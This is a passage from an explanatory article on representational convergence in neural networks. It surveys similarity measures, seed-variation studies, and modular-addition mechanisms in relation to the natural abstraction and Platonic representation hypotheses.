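# Do independently trained neural networks converge on shared abstractions?

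## What is claimed and how similarity between networks is measured

A neural network is a computer program with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the program does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Two teams that train networks separately end up with different weights. Yet when researchers feed the same photographs to both networks and compare the intermediate results, they often find that the networks group the photographs in much the same way. Researchers study this similarity under the names representational convergence, representational alignment and universality, and they disagree about how strong it is, how to measure it and what produces it.

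A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and turns it into a new list, with one number for each of the layer's units, or neurons. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. It is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The representations of *N* inputs at a layer of *D* units form a table with *N* rows and *D* columns, one row per input, in the notation of the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023).

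Networks can differ in their architecture (the number, width and wiring of the layers), in their training data, and in their objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. They can also differ in modality, the kind of data they take in, such as images, text, audio or video. The smallest possible difference is in the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data, so training two networks that differ only in their seed is the closest the field has to repeating an experiment.

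### Two hypotheses

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment theory, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH), which has three parts. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A resistor contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but only its resistance affects the rest of the circuit, because noise along the wires wipes out everything else. The second is that these small summaries are the concepts humans already use, such as trees, cars or temperature. The third is that a wide variety of learners, including artificial ones, will come to use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth's interest is practical. People care about trees and other people rather than the positions of atoms, so anyone who wants a machine to pursue human aims has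 to describe those aims using concepts the machine also has, which it will if the hypothesis holds.

The word "summary" needs a sharper meaning before anyone can test this, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, supply one. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing it directly. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the observed parts of a system and $\Lambda$ a latent. They call $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that the parts are independent of one another once $\Lambda$ is known:

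$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires that each part alone is enough to recover $\Lambda$, so that for every $i$ there is a function $f_i$ with

$$\Lambda = f_i(X_i).$$

The temperature of settled air in a closed room is an everyday example of a natural latent. The parts are the detailed molecular states of several well-separated patches of air. Measuring any one patch gives the temperature of the whole room, which is redundancy. Given that temperature, the exact motion of molecules by the window carries no further information about the motion by the door, which is mediation. Many familiar variables meet only one of the conditions. A loaded die's rolls are independent given its bias, but the bias cannot be determined from a single roll. The colour of a bicycle can be recovered from any small patch of its paintwork in a photograph, but the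 patches may also share other properties, such as lighting. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell require that the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, the uncertainty left about $\Lambda$ after seeing one part, stays below some small $\varepsilon$. A system need not have a natural latent.

The other hypothesis came out of experiments with trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow, they are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when their data, objectives and modalities differ. By this they mean a representation of the joint distribution of the events that generate the data, roughly which things occur together and how often. The convergence should be visible in how networks arrange their inputs in representation space. On this view, photographs and captions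 are two projections of the same events, and the name alludes to the shadows in Plato's cave. Their best-known evidence is that larger language models arrange captions more like the way vision models arrange the matching pictures.

People often mention the Platonic representation hypothesis (PRH) and the NAH together, and Wentworth and Lorell cite the 2024 results as a sign that modern networks share internal concepts. But the PRH is about the geometry of vectors, meaning which inputs lie close together and how far apart the others are, while the NAH is about which variables a learner comes to have. Two networks could both record the temperature of a scene and still differ in geometry, because temperature accounts for most of the differences between vectors in one network and almost none in the other. Conversely, two networks may place a thousand pictures in nearly the same arrangement, but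 this alone does not establish that either network contains a variable with the two properties of a natural latent, or that the arrangement follows distinctions a human would draw. Evidence for the PRH therefore supports the NAH only with a further argument.

### Scores for comparing two representations

Researchers can't compare two networks by subtracting one's vectors from the other's. Layers of different networks often have different widths, and the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks might do exactly the same thing with their units in a different order. Researchers must therefore first decide which differences between the two sets of vectors to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues call this decision crucial, and for each measure of representational similarity in their survey, they list the changes of coordinates that don't affect its score.

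Most of the measures avoid the problem by comparing relations between inputs instead of the vectors themselves. The researcher picks an evaluation set of *m* inputs and runs it through both models. Where one model takes images and the other text, each item is a pair, a picture and its caption. For each model one then computes the kernel, the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs,

$$K_{ij} = \langle h(x_i), h(x_j) \rangle,$$

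where $h(x_i)$ is the representation of input $i$ and the brackets stand for the inner product (multiply the two vectors unit by unit and add up). The kernel has *m* rows and *m* columns whatever the width of the layer, so the kernels of two very different models are directly comparable.

**Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN)** uses the least of this information. For each input $i$, list the $k$ inputs closest to it in model A and the $k$ closest in model B, written $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, and take the average share that the two lists have in common:

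$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{mk} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \right|.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues, whose main results rest on it, used the ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand inputs. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a closely related measure that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. The two scores are not interchangeable. If five neighbours out of ten agree, mKNN is 0.5 and the related measure is 5/15, or about 0.33.

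**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses every entry of the kernel. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks. First subtract from each model's vectors their average, so that the cloud of points sits around zero, and compute the kernels $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ of the two models from these centred vectors. Then

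$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij} \bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two kernels, each treated as a single long vector. It is 1 when the kernels are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The measure is called linear CKA when the similarity used is the plain inner product, which is the usual choice.

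Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in terms of the main directions along which each cloud of points spreads out. Each pair of directions, one from each model, contributes according to how well the two match, multiplied by the variance along both. A few directions with large variance can therefore determine the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that, as a result, duplicating a feature changes linear CKA although it adds no information. If a layer has one unit for brightness and one for shape, and someone adds ninety-nine copies of the brightness unit, brightness then weighs a hundred times as much in every inner product.

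**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** is older and comes from neuroscience, where researchers used it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. It starts from distances: for each model, write down the distance between every pair of inputs, which gives two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ numbers, and correlate the lists,

$$\text{RSA} = \rho\left(\text{vec}(D^A), \text{vec}(D^B)\right),$$

where $D^A$ and $D^B$ are the tables of distances and vec lists each pair once. Both the distance and the correlation $\rho$ are open to choice. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses Spearman's rank correlation, for which only the order of the distances matters. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation takes their sizes into account as well.

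**Rotation** takes the direct route and tries to lay one cloud of points on top of the other. If $R$ and $R'$ are the two tables of vectors, of equal width, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix $Q$ that brings them closest,

$$d(R, R') = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The condition on $Q$ allows rotations, reflections and reorderings of the units, that is, the maps that keep all lengths and angles. Here 0 means a perfect match and larger values a worse one. Unlike the kernel-based scores, the procedure also yields a map, which one can then use to carry a vector from one model into the other.

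The table shows what happens to each score when only one model's vectors are altered. The entries for mKNN and RSA assume straight-line distances. Klabunde and colleagues note that the results for both can change with other distance measures.

| Change to one model's vectors | mKNN | Linear CKA | RSA | Rotation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, reflect or reorder the units | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
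| Multiply everything by one positive number | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes, unless one first scales both tables to the same size |
| Add the same vector to every input | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes, unless one first centres both tables |
| Distort all distances but keep their order | no effect | can change | no effect with rank correlation | can change |
| Stretch some directions more than others | can change | can change | can change | can change |

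Researchers once disagreed about the last row, which concerns invertible linear changes to a layer. A network can undo any such change by making the opposite change in the next layer's weights, which leaves its output the same. It therefore seems natural to want a score that ignores these changes, as canonical correlation analysis does, a statistical method used in several earlier studies. Kornblith and colleagues objected, first, that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the evaluation set, every score of this type gives the same value for any representation of full rank, because a linear map can then turn almost any arrangement of the points into almost any other. Second, they argued that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns the directions of largest variation first, so the relative size of directions results from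 learning and not from an arbitrary choice of notation. The field has largely accepted their view, although the resulting scores depend heavily on a few large directions.

### Two examples on a line

How much the choice of score matters is easiest to see with representations of a single number each, so that every input is a point on a line. In one dimension the kernel entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is just $x_i x_j$, the double sums in CKA become squares of single sums, and linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two lists of positions:

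$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2},$$

with $x$ and $y$ measured from their averages.

**Example (a).** Model A places five inputs at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15. Model B places the same inputs, in the same order, at 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1000. In both models, the first two inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, and the nearest neighbour of each later input is the one before it. All five inputs therefore have the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the one-nearest-neighbour overlap is 5/5 = 1.

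For CKA, the averages are 5.2 and 222.2. The centred positions are −5.2, −4.2, −2.2, 1.8 and 9.8 in A, and −222.2, −221.2, −212.2, −122.2 and 777.8 in B. Their squares sum to 148.8 and 763,236.8, and their products to 9,953.8. Hence

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{9953.8^2}{148.8 \times 763236.8} \approx 0.87.$$

The neighbours agree perfectly and the kernels do not, because B spreads the far inputs out much more than A does.

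**Example (b).** Model A places six inputs at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, forming two tight groups far apart. Model B places them at 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101, which swaps two inputs within each group. The nearest neighbours of inputs one, two and three are inputs two, one and two in A, but three, three and one in B. None of them match, and the same is true in the other group, so the overlap is 0/6 = 0.

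Both lists have the average 51⅓, and since they contain the same six numbers, their centred squares have the same sum, about 15,009.33. The centred products sum to about 15,001.33. So

$$\text{CKA} = \left(\frac{15001.33}{15009.33}\right)^2 \approx 0.999.$$

This is because the gap between the groups accounts for 15,000 of the 15,009.33, and the positions within the groups, on which the models disagree, account for the remaining 9.33. With only the first three inputs as the evaluation set, the same formula would have given a CKA of about 0.02.

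The other scores, computed on the same points, do not line up behind either verdict:

| Score | Example (a) | Example (b) |
|---|---|---|
| mKNN, one neighbour | 1 | 0 |
| mKNN, two neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.87 | 0.999 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 1 | 0.73 |
| RSA, ordinary correlation | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Rotation distance (0 is best), after centring and scaling each list to unit length | 0.36 | 0.03 |

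In example (b), raising *k* from one to two moves mKNN from its minimum to its maximum, because the two nearest neighbours of any input are the other members of its group. So a claim that two networks have similar representations is incomplete unless it specifies the score, the evaluation set and, where applicable, the number of neighbours. The raw values also have no fixed meaning, because even randomly paired inputs produce some agreement.

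Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, classify the scores by what each depends on. Knowing all distances up to a common scale determines their order, which determines how each input ranks the others, which in turn determines its set of nearest neighbours. None of these steps can be reversed. Linear CKA depends on the distances up to scale, rank-based RSA on their order, and mKNN only on the neighbour sets. A CKA of exactly 1 therefore guarantees an mKNN of 1, but example (b) shows that a CKA of 0.999 guarantees very little about mKNN. The paper adds that the PRH, in its idealised form, is a claim about all the distances, while its main evidence uses neighbour sets, one of the weaker forms of agreement.

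Huh and colleagues report that they began with CKA and saw only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same modality. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, arguing that CKA is too strict because the exact similarity of an orange to Bill Gates, for example, may not matter much. The argument is reasonable. Whether two models agree about which things are alike is arguably the more interesting question, and in example (a) they clearly do. But a measure adopted after another had shown little alignment needs more checking than one fixed in advance. Huh and colleagues did publish results for several alternatives alongside it.

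The natural abstraction hypothesis uses a different standard of sameness. Wentworth and Lorell count two latents as equivalent when each determines the other. By that standard the models in both examples agree completely, because an input's position in A determines its position in B, and vice versa. But the standard is far too easy to meet when applied to whole representations. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a similarity score for much the same reason. If every layer of a network is invertible, each one contains all the information in the input, so any two layers would count as equivalent, however differently they arrange that information. Mutual determination is informative only for a variable that is much smaller than the input and omits most of its detail, and none of the scores above is designed to find such a variable.

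## Networks that differ only in their random start

Two similarity scores can disagree about six points on a line, and they can also disagree about real networks that differ only in their random seed. Such networks usually reach almost the same accuracy, but they could do so with different representations. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers reported results ranging from almost no similarity between the representations to near identity.

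### Pairing single units

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network was modelled on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. All four copies named the right object in 58.65 to 58.84 per cent of the validation images. The early layers are convolutional, meaning that each unit is a small filter that slides across the image and outputs one number per position. Li and colleagues correlated the output of every unit in one network with that of every unit in the same layer of another. They then used these correlations to pair units across the networks, first letting several units share a partner and then requiring one-to-one matches.

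Some filters had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had no close match. In the first layer, 17 per cent of the units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. Mutual information, which also picks up non-linear dependence, gave similar results.

A unit without a partner may still represent something that the other network also represents. One network might spread its sensitivity to faces over six filters and the other over five, so a one-to-one assignment would pair the sixth with an unrelated filter. Li and colleagues therefore trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. In the first layer, the map used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit, with an error of 0.235, compared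 with 0.170 for a map without the penalty. In the second layer, it used an average of 2.5 units, with an error of 0.39. This is a modest success, since an error of about 0.5 means that the map predicts almost nothing.

From the third layer on, the maps did poorly with or without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations really differed or the fitting had failed. Their figures suggest that fitting was at least part of the problem. In the fourth layer, an unpenalised map had a higher error (0.478) than a lightly penalised one (0.423), even though it could have had the same weights.

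They also clustered the units of both networks together and found groups of units that responded to the same feature but differed in number between the networks. For example, four units in one network and three in the other responded to green objects. They concluded that networks share certain small subspaces but not the units that span them.

### Matching subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of a shared subspace into a strict test. They write a neuron $v$ as the vector $\mathbf{z}_v$ of its outputs over all the inputs. A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of such vectors. If a group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other can produce exactly the same weighted sums, the next layer can learn the same things from either. Allowing for a small error $\varepsilon$, the two groups match if

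$$\text{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \text{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)) \le \varepsilon \lVert \mathbf{z}_x \rVert \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

and the same holds with the networks exchanged. Here span means the set of all weighted sums, and dist the distance to the nearest of them.

Suppose two networks have two neurons each, and we record each neuron's activations on two inputs. The neurons in one network give (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those in the other give (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first neurons match and the second do not, but the pairs match as a whole because linear combinations of either pair can produce any vector in the plane.

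Wang and colleagues proved that every pair of layers has a single largest match, which contains all the others. The procedure for finding it starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removes any neuron that the other layer's remaining neurons cannot reproduce to within $\varepsilon$, until there are none left to remove. Their similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks per experiment, using two standard families of image classifier, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In most convolutional layers very few neurons matched between networks, and in the deeper networks almost none did. More matched in layers near the input and in some near the output, but the researchers discounted both results. They argued that filters near the input have few parameters and so little room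 to differ, and that layers near the output must be similar because both networks give mostly correct answers. Even in these layers, small groups of neurons rarely matched, so the agreement was between whole layers rather than identifiable small groups. The researchers left open whether the networks had learned different things or the test was the wrong one.

### Giving more weight to the larger directions

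The test of Wang and colleagues treats every direction of variation alike, however small. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, had reason to doubt that all directions matter equally. Canonical correlation analysis finds the direction in each network whose values correlate most strongly with one in the other, then the next best pair, and so on. When Morcos and colleagues compared a network during training with its own final state, many of these correlations went on changing well after its accuracy had levelled off. They took the unsettled directions to be noise and gave each correlation $\rho_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, according to how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for:

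$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i.$$

They used this distance to compare five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five trained on the same pictures with the labels randomly shuffled, in the same way for all five. All ten networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. The networks with shuffled labels could only memorise, because nothing in a picture predicted its label. In the early layers, the networks within each group were equally similar to one another. In the later layers, the networks with true labels were clearly closer to one another, though still far apart, while the memorising networks were as far from each other as from the networks with true labels.

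Morcos and colleagues also varied layer width from a quarter to seven times the standard size. Wider networks ended up more alike, and across pairs the correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Width may cause both trends, so the correlation does not show that agreement makes networks accurate. Wider networks could also become more alike without representing the world better. In the limit of infinite width, theorists can treat each unit as a random draw from one common distribution. Two layers with enough draws then cover that distribution equally well, whatever the seed, so the distance between them goes to zero.

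Kornblith and colleagues assumed that networks with different seeds should be similar, and used that assumption to test similarity scores. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, picked a layer in one copy and looked for the most similar layer in another. With linear CKA, the best match was the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 45.4 per cent with linear regression, 11.1 per cent with the weighted score of Morcos and colleagues, and 1.4 or 10.6 per cent with plain averages of canonical correlations, depending on the variant. But all the scores did reasonably well on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

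A score could not pick out the right layer almost every time if the copies had nothing in common, though it is somewhat circular to choose a score because it finds similarity and then cite that similarity. The test shows that corresponding layers are more alike than other layers, but not how alike they are. Kornblith and colleagues partly answered this by checking which directions the copies shared. These were mainly the ones with the largest variance, and there were far fewer of them than units. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, as many as CIFAR-10 has classes. They also confirmed that wider networks are more alike, with CKA approaching 1 in the widest.

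### Why the answers conflict

A hypothetical example shows how one pair of networks could have satisfied all these researchers. Each network has a layer of 100 units. The two layers share ten directions, each with variance 10. Each layer also has 90 directions of its own, each with variance 1 and uncorrelated with anything in the other network. Every unit mixes all of its layer's directions evenly, so each unit has a variance of 1.9, of which 1.0 is shared and 0.9 is private.

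Two units from different networks can correlate at most at 1/1.9, or 0.53, and most pairs fall short of that. No weighted sum of the other network's units can reproduce a unit's private part, so every unit lies at a distance of $\sqrt{0.9/1.9} \approx 0.69$ of its own length from the other network's span. For linear CKA, each direction counts by its squared variance:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10 \times 10^2}{10 \times 10^2 + 90 \times 1^2} = \frac{1000}{1090} \approx 0.92.$$

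| What one compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Single units, by correlation | at most 0.53 |
| Subspaces, by largest match, for any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.68 | 0 |
| All pairs of canonical directions, by plain average | 0.10 |
| Kernels, by linear CKA | 0.92 |

These results are all valid, but they concern different questions about the same arrangement, in which a few strong directions recur across networks and many weak ones do not. Measurements by Kornblith and colleagues suggest that real networks resemble this arrangement, at least on CIFAR-10.

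Whether the weak directions matter is less clear. The drift that Morcos and colleagues saw after accuracy levelled off suggests that many do not. But Li and colleagues noticed that the least active units in the second layer seemed to respond to rare, specific things. Anything that rarely occurs in the evaluation set adds little variance, so two networks could represent it completely differently without lowering their CKA much.

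Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, used RSA to locate a disagreement of this sort. Changing only the initial weights left accuracy about the same but substantially altered the distances between images in the middle and later layers. The categories lay in largely the same positions relative to one another across networks, but the arrangement of individual images within a category differed, much as in example (b) of the previous section.

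Later work mostly accepts that networks have something in common and tries to identify it. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a growing, though not universal, consensus that good networks represent similar data similarly. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) notes that changing the seed, among other things, gives a network coordinates that make no sense in another network. Describing each input by its angles to a set of examples that both networks have seen makes the descriptions comparable. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared vision models with language models, which differ in far more than their seed. The two kinds of model agreed robustly on which inputs belong together but much less on the distances between them.

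### What repeated training can show about abstractions

Networks of the same design, trained from different seeds on the same labelled pictures, learn roughly the same few dominant distinctions, whichever units they use to express them. A shared task is not enough to produce this agreement, because networks that memorised shuffled labels also had identical pictures and targets, yet they diverged in their later layers. Agreement in those layers seems to require a regularity that connects the pictures to the labels. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts agreement only where the data have a compact summary. It also fits the view of Morcos and colleagues that a network has fewer ways to generalise than to memorise.

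The part that recurs may also depend a good deal on the experimenters' choices. Ten shared dimensions in a network trained to sort pictures into ten classes could be little more than the ten classes, which people chose and wrote into the training data. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about a wide variety of learners, but these networks have the same architecture, pictures, labels and training procedure. Even a small difference in training can matter. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights), the networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate.

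Disagreement between seeds is therefore more informative than agreement. A variable that one network learns and an otherwise identical network with a different seed does not is unlikely to be one that most learners will come to use. But the second network may have learned the variable even if none of its units matches the unit that carries it in the first, because a group of units may carry it together. To establish that the variable is absent, one has to show that it can't be recovered from anything in the second network, and the failed maps of Li and colleagues illustrate how hard that is.

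## Networks that behave alike but work differently inside

Researchers can more easily show that a network lacks a variable when the network is small enough to inspect in full, or when mathematicians already know how its task can be solved. Several groups have used such cases to look for networks that perform equally well but compute differently. Another approach is to test whether networks with equal scores still give the same answers on unfamiliar inputs.

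### One picture from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each draw a single image. Such a network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image that shows its entire behaviour. Each hidden unit's output can be drawn in the same way, which makes the whole computation visible.

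Kumar and colleagues' main example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors saw fifteen pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site mutated the networks that generated those pictures to make the next generation. The site set no target. Among the skull's ancestors, left-right symmetry came first, then something like a face, and finally a skull. The researchers rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the picture, which it did almost perfectly.

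In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate hidden units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has no symmetry before the output layer, and its hidden units show irregular patches that bear little resemblance to a skull. Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. Changing some single weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or closes one eye while the picture remains a skull, whereas changing a weight in the trained network only distorts the picture. They call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms produce the two halves of one symmetric pattern, and entangled because features that should vary independently interfere with one another.

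One objection is that the trained network may contain the same tidy features, spread across many units. Kumar and colleagues replied by redrawing the hidden layers along their main directions of variation. They also moved all the weights together in random directions, which doesn't depend on how one divides a layer into units. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more generally that two representations can be equivalent on everything one observes and still respond differently to an intervention.

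The experiment does not isolate gradient descent as the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary method, when aimed directly at a Picbreeder image, produced more bloated networks than the original search had. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm. People also chose every ancestor of the skull, so the evolved network unsurprisingly varies in ways they find meaningful.

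A single picture is a weak test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The pattern shared by a skull's two halves would be a natural latent across many different symmetric skulls, but it never varies when a network is trained on one fixed skull. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain and suggest training on two skulls, then four, then very many, to see whether the separate mechanisms merge.

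### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is a richer task that is still small enough to analyse. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add modulo 59, where counting starts again at 0 after 58. A clock face adds modulo 12 in the same way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

In the networks they analysed most closely, the vectors for the numbers lie on circles. On one such circle, the number $t$ has the vector

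$$E_t = (\cos wt, \sin wt), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59},$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, determines how far round the circle each step of one goes. Zhong and colleagues described two ways of getting from the vectors of $a$ and $b$ to their sum.

The clock algorithm, which other researchers had found in a similar network, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates of $E_a$ by coordinates of $E_b$, as in the formula for $\cos(x+y)$. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

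The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two vectors instead:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The direction on the right depends only on $a+b$, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line as the midpoint of 12 and 1. The line is at half the angle of the answer, and the network can double that angle using absolute values alone, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting score is

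$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor lets one recognise the algorithm without looking inside the network. It is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums. Networks compensate by adding the scores from several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three circles gave 91.4 per cent. On each of the three, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

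Which algorithm appeared depended on the network's design. A Transformer's attention step computes each input's weight from the inputs themselves, so it can in effect multiply inputs together. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with fixed, equal weights in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed weights used the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention used the clock. The switch between the two was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to use the clock.

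Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, and looked at all the units of one frequency together. The clock network's points filled a disc, as the pizza network's did, whereas they would have lain on a circle if the network had already added the angles by this stage. Two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that both networks use the same procedure. Each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and groups with different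 spacings together single out the right one.

The rebuttal is convincing about the layer it examines, and it removes what had looked like a clear counterexample to convergence, but it does not show that all the networks are alike. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the correct answer's score is of $a-b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Their outputs therefore differ considerably, even if both start from a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a network given the two input vectors end to end, instead of added together, forms a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. They put the disc and the torus in one class because projecting the torus onto two dimensions gives the disc.

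Linear CKA, a similarity score, would distinguish these shapes. For ideal shapes of one frequency, over all 59 × 59 pairs of inputs, the score is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, between the disc and the torus. It is 0 between the disc and the clock algorithm's circle, because the coordinates of $a+b$ have no linear correlation with those of $a$ or $b$ alone.

### Different members of one family

Modular addition is a special case of combining two operations from a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, and so do the rotations of a clock hand. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two operations $a$ and $b$ from a group and output the combined operation $ab$.

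Their explanation of how the networks do this relies on matrix representations, which are unrelated to the vectors that machine learning researchers call representations. A matrix representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every operation, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

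$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. The score is at its maximum when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, with one matrix representation for each frequency.

Every finite group has a limited list of basic matrix representations from which all others can be built, and a network can use any selection that distinguishes the group's operations. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each, and found that the networks all used basic representations but varied in which ones. In 50 further runs on the reorderings of five objects, most networks used two representations and some used more. One common choice was the simplest, which records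 only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps. Another was a set of 4 × 4 matrices. Other representations were less common, and one never appeared. Simplicity predicted the choice only loosely, and networks often used one set of matrices when an equally small set would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, the claim that similar training produces the same features and mechanisms in every network, from weak universality, the claim that networks follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Their results support only the weak claim. Someone who has fully decoded one of these networks can predict what kind of mechanism the next will contain, but not which matrices it will use.

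How much this matters depends on the standard for calling two representations the same. Suppose two networks add modulo 59 with the same algorithm, but one places the numbers on a circle of frequency 3 and the other on a circle of frequency 17. Linear CKA between the two circles is 0. Because 59 is prime, each number has its own place on both circles, so its position on one determines its position on the other. By Wentworth and Lorell's standard for latents, the networks therefore have the same variable. This supports natural abstractions only slightly, because any network must distinguish the numbers to add them correctly.

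The family may also be incomplete. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives theoretical support for the role of these basic matrix representations. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict criterion for circular vectors, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

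### Equal scores and different rules

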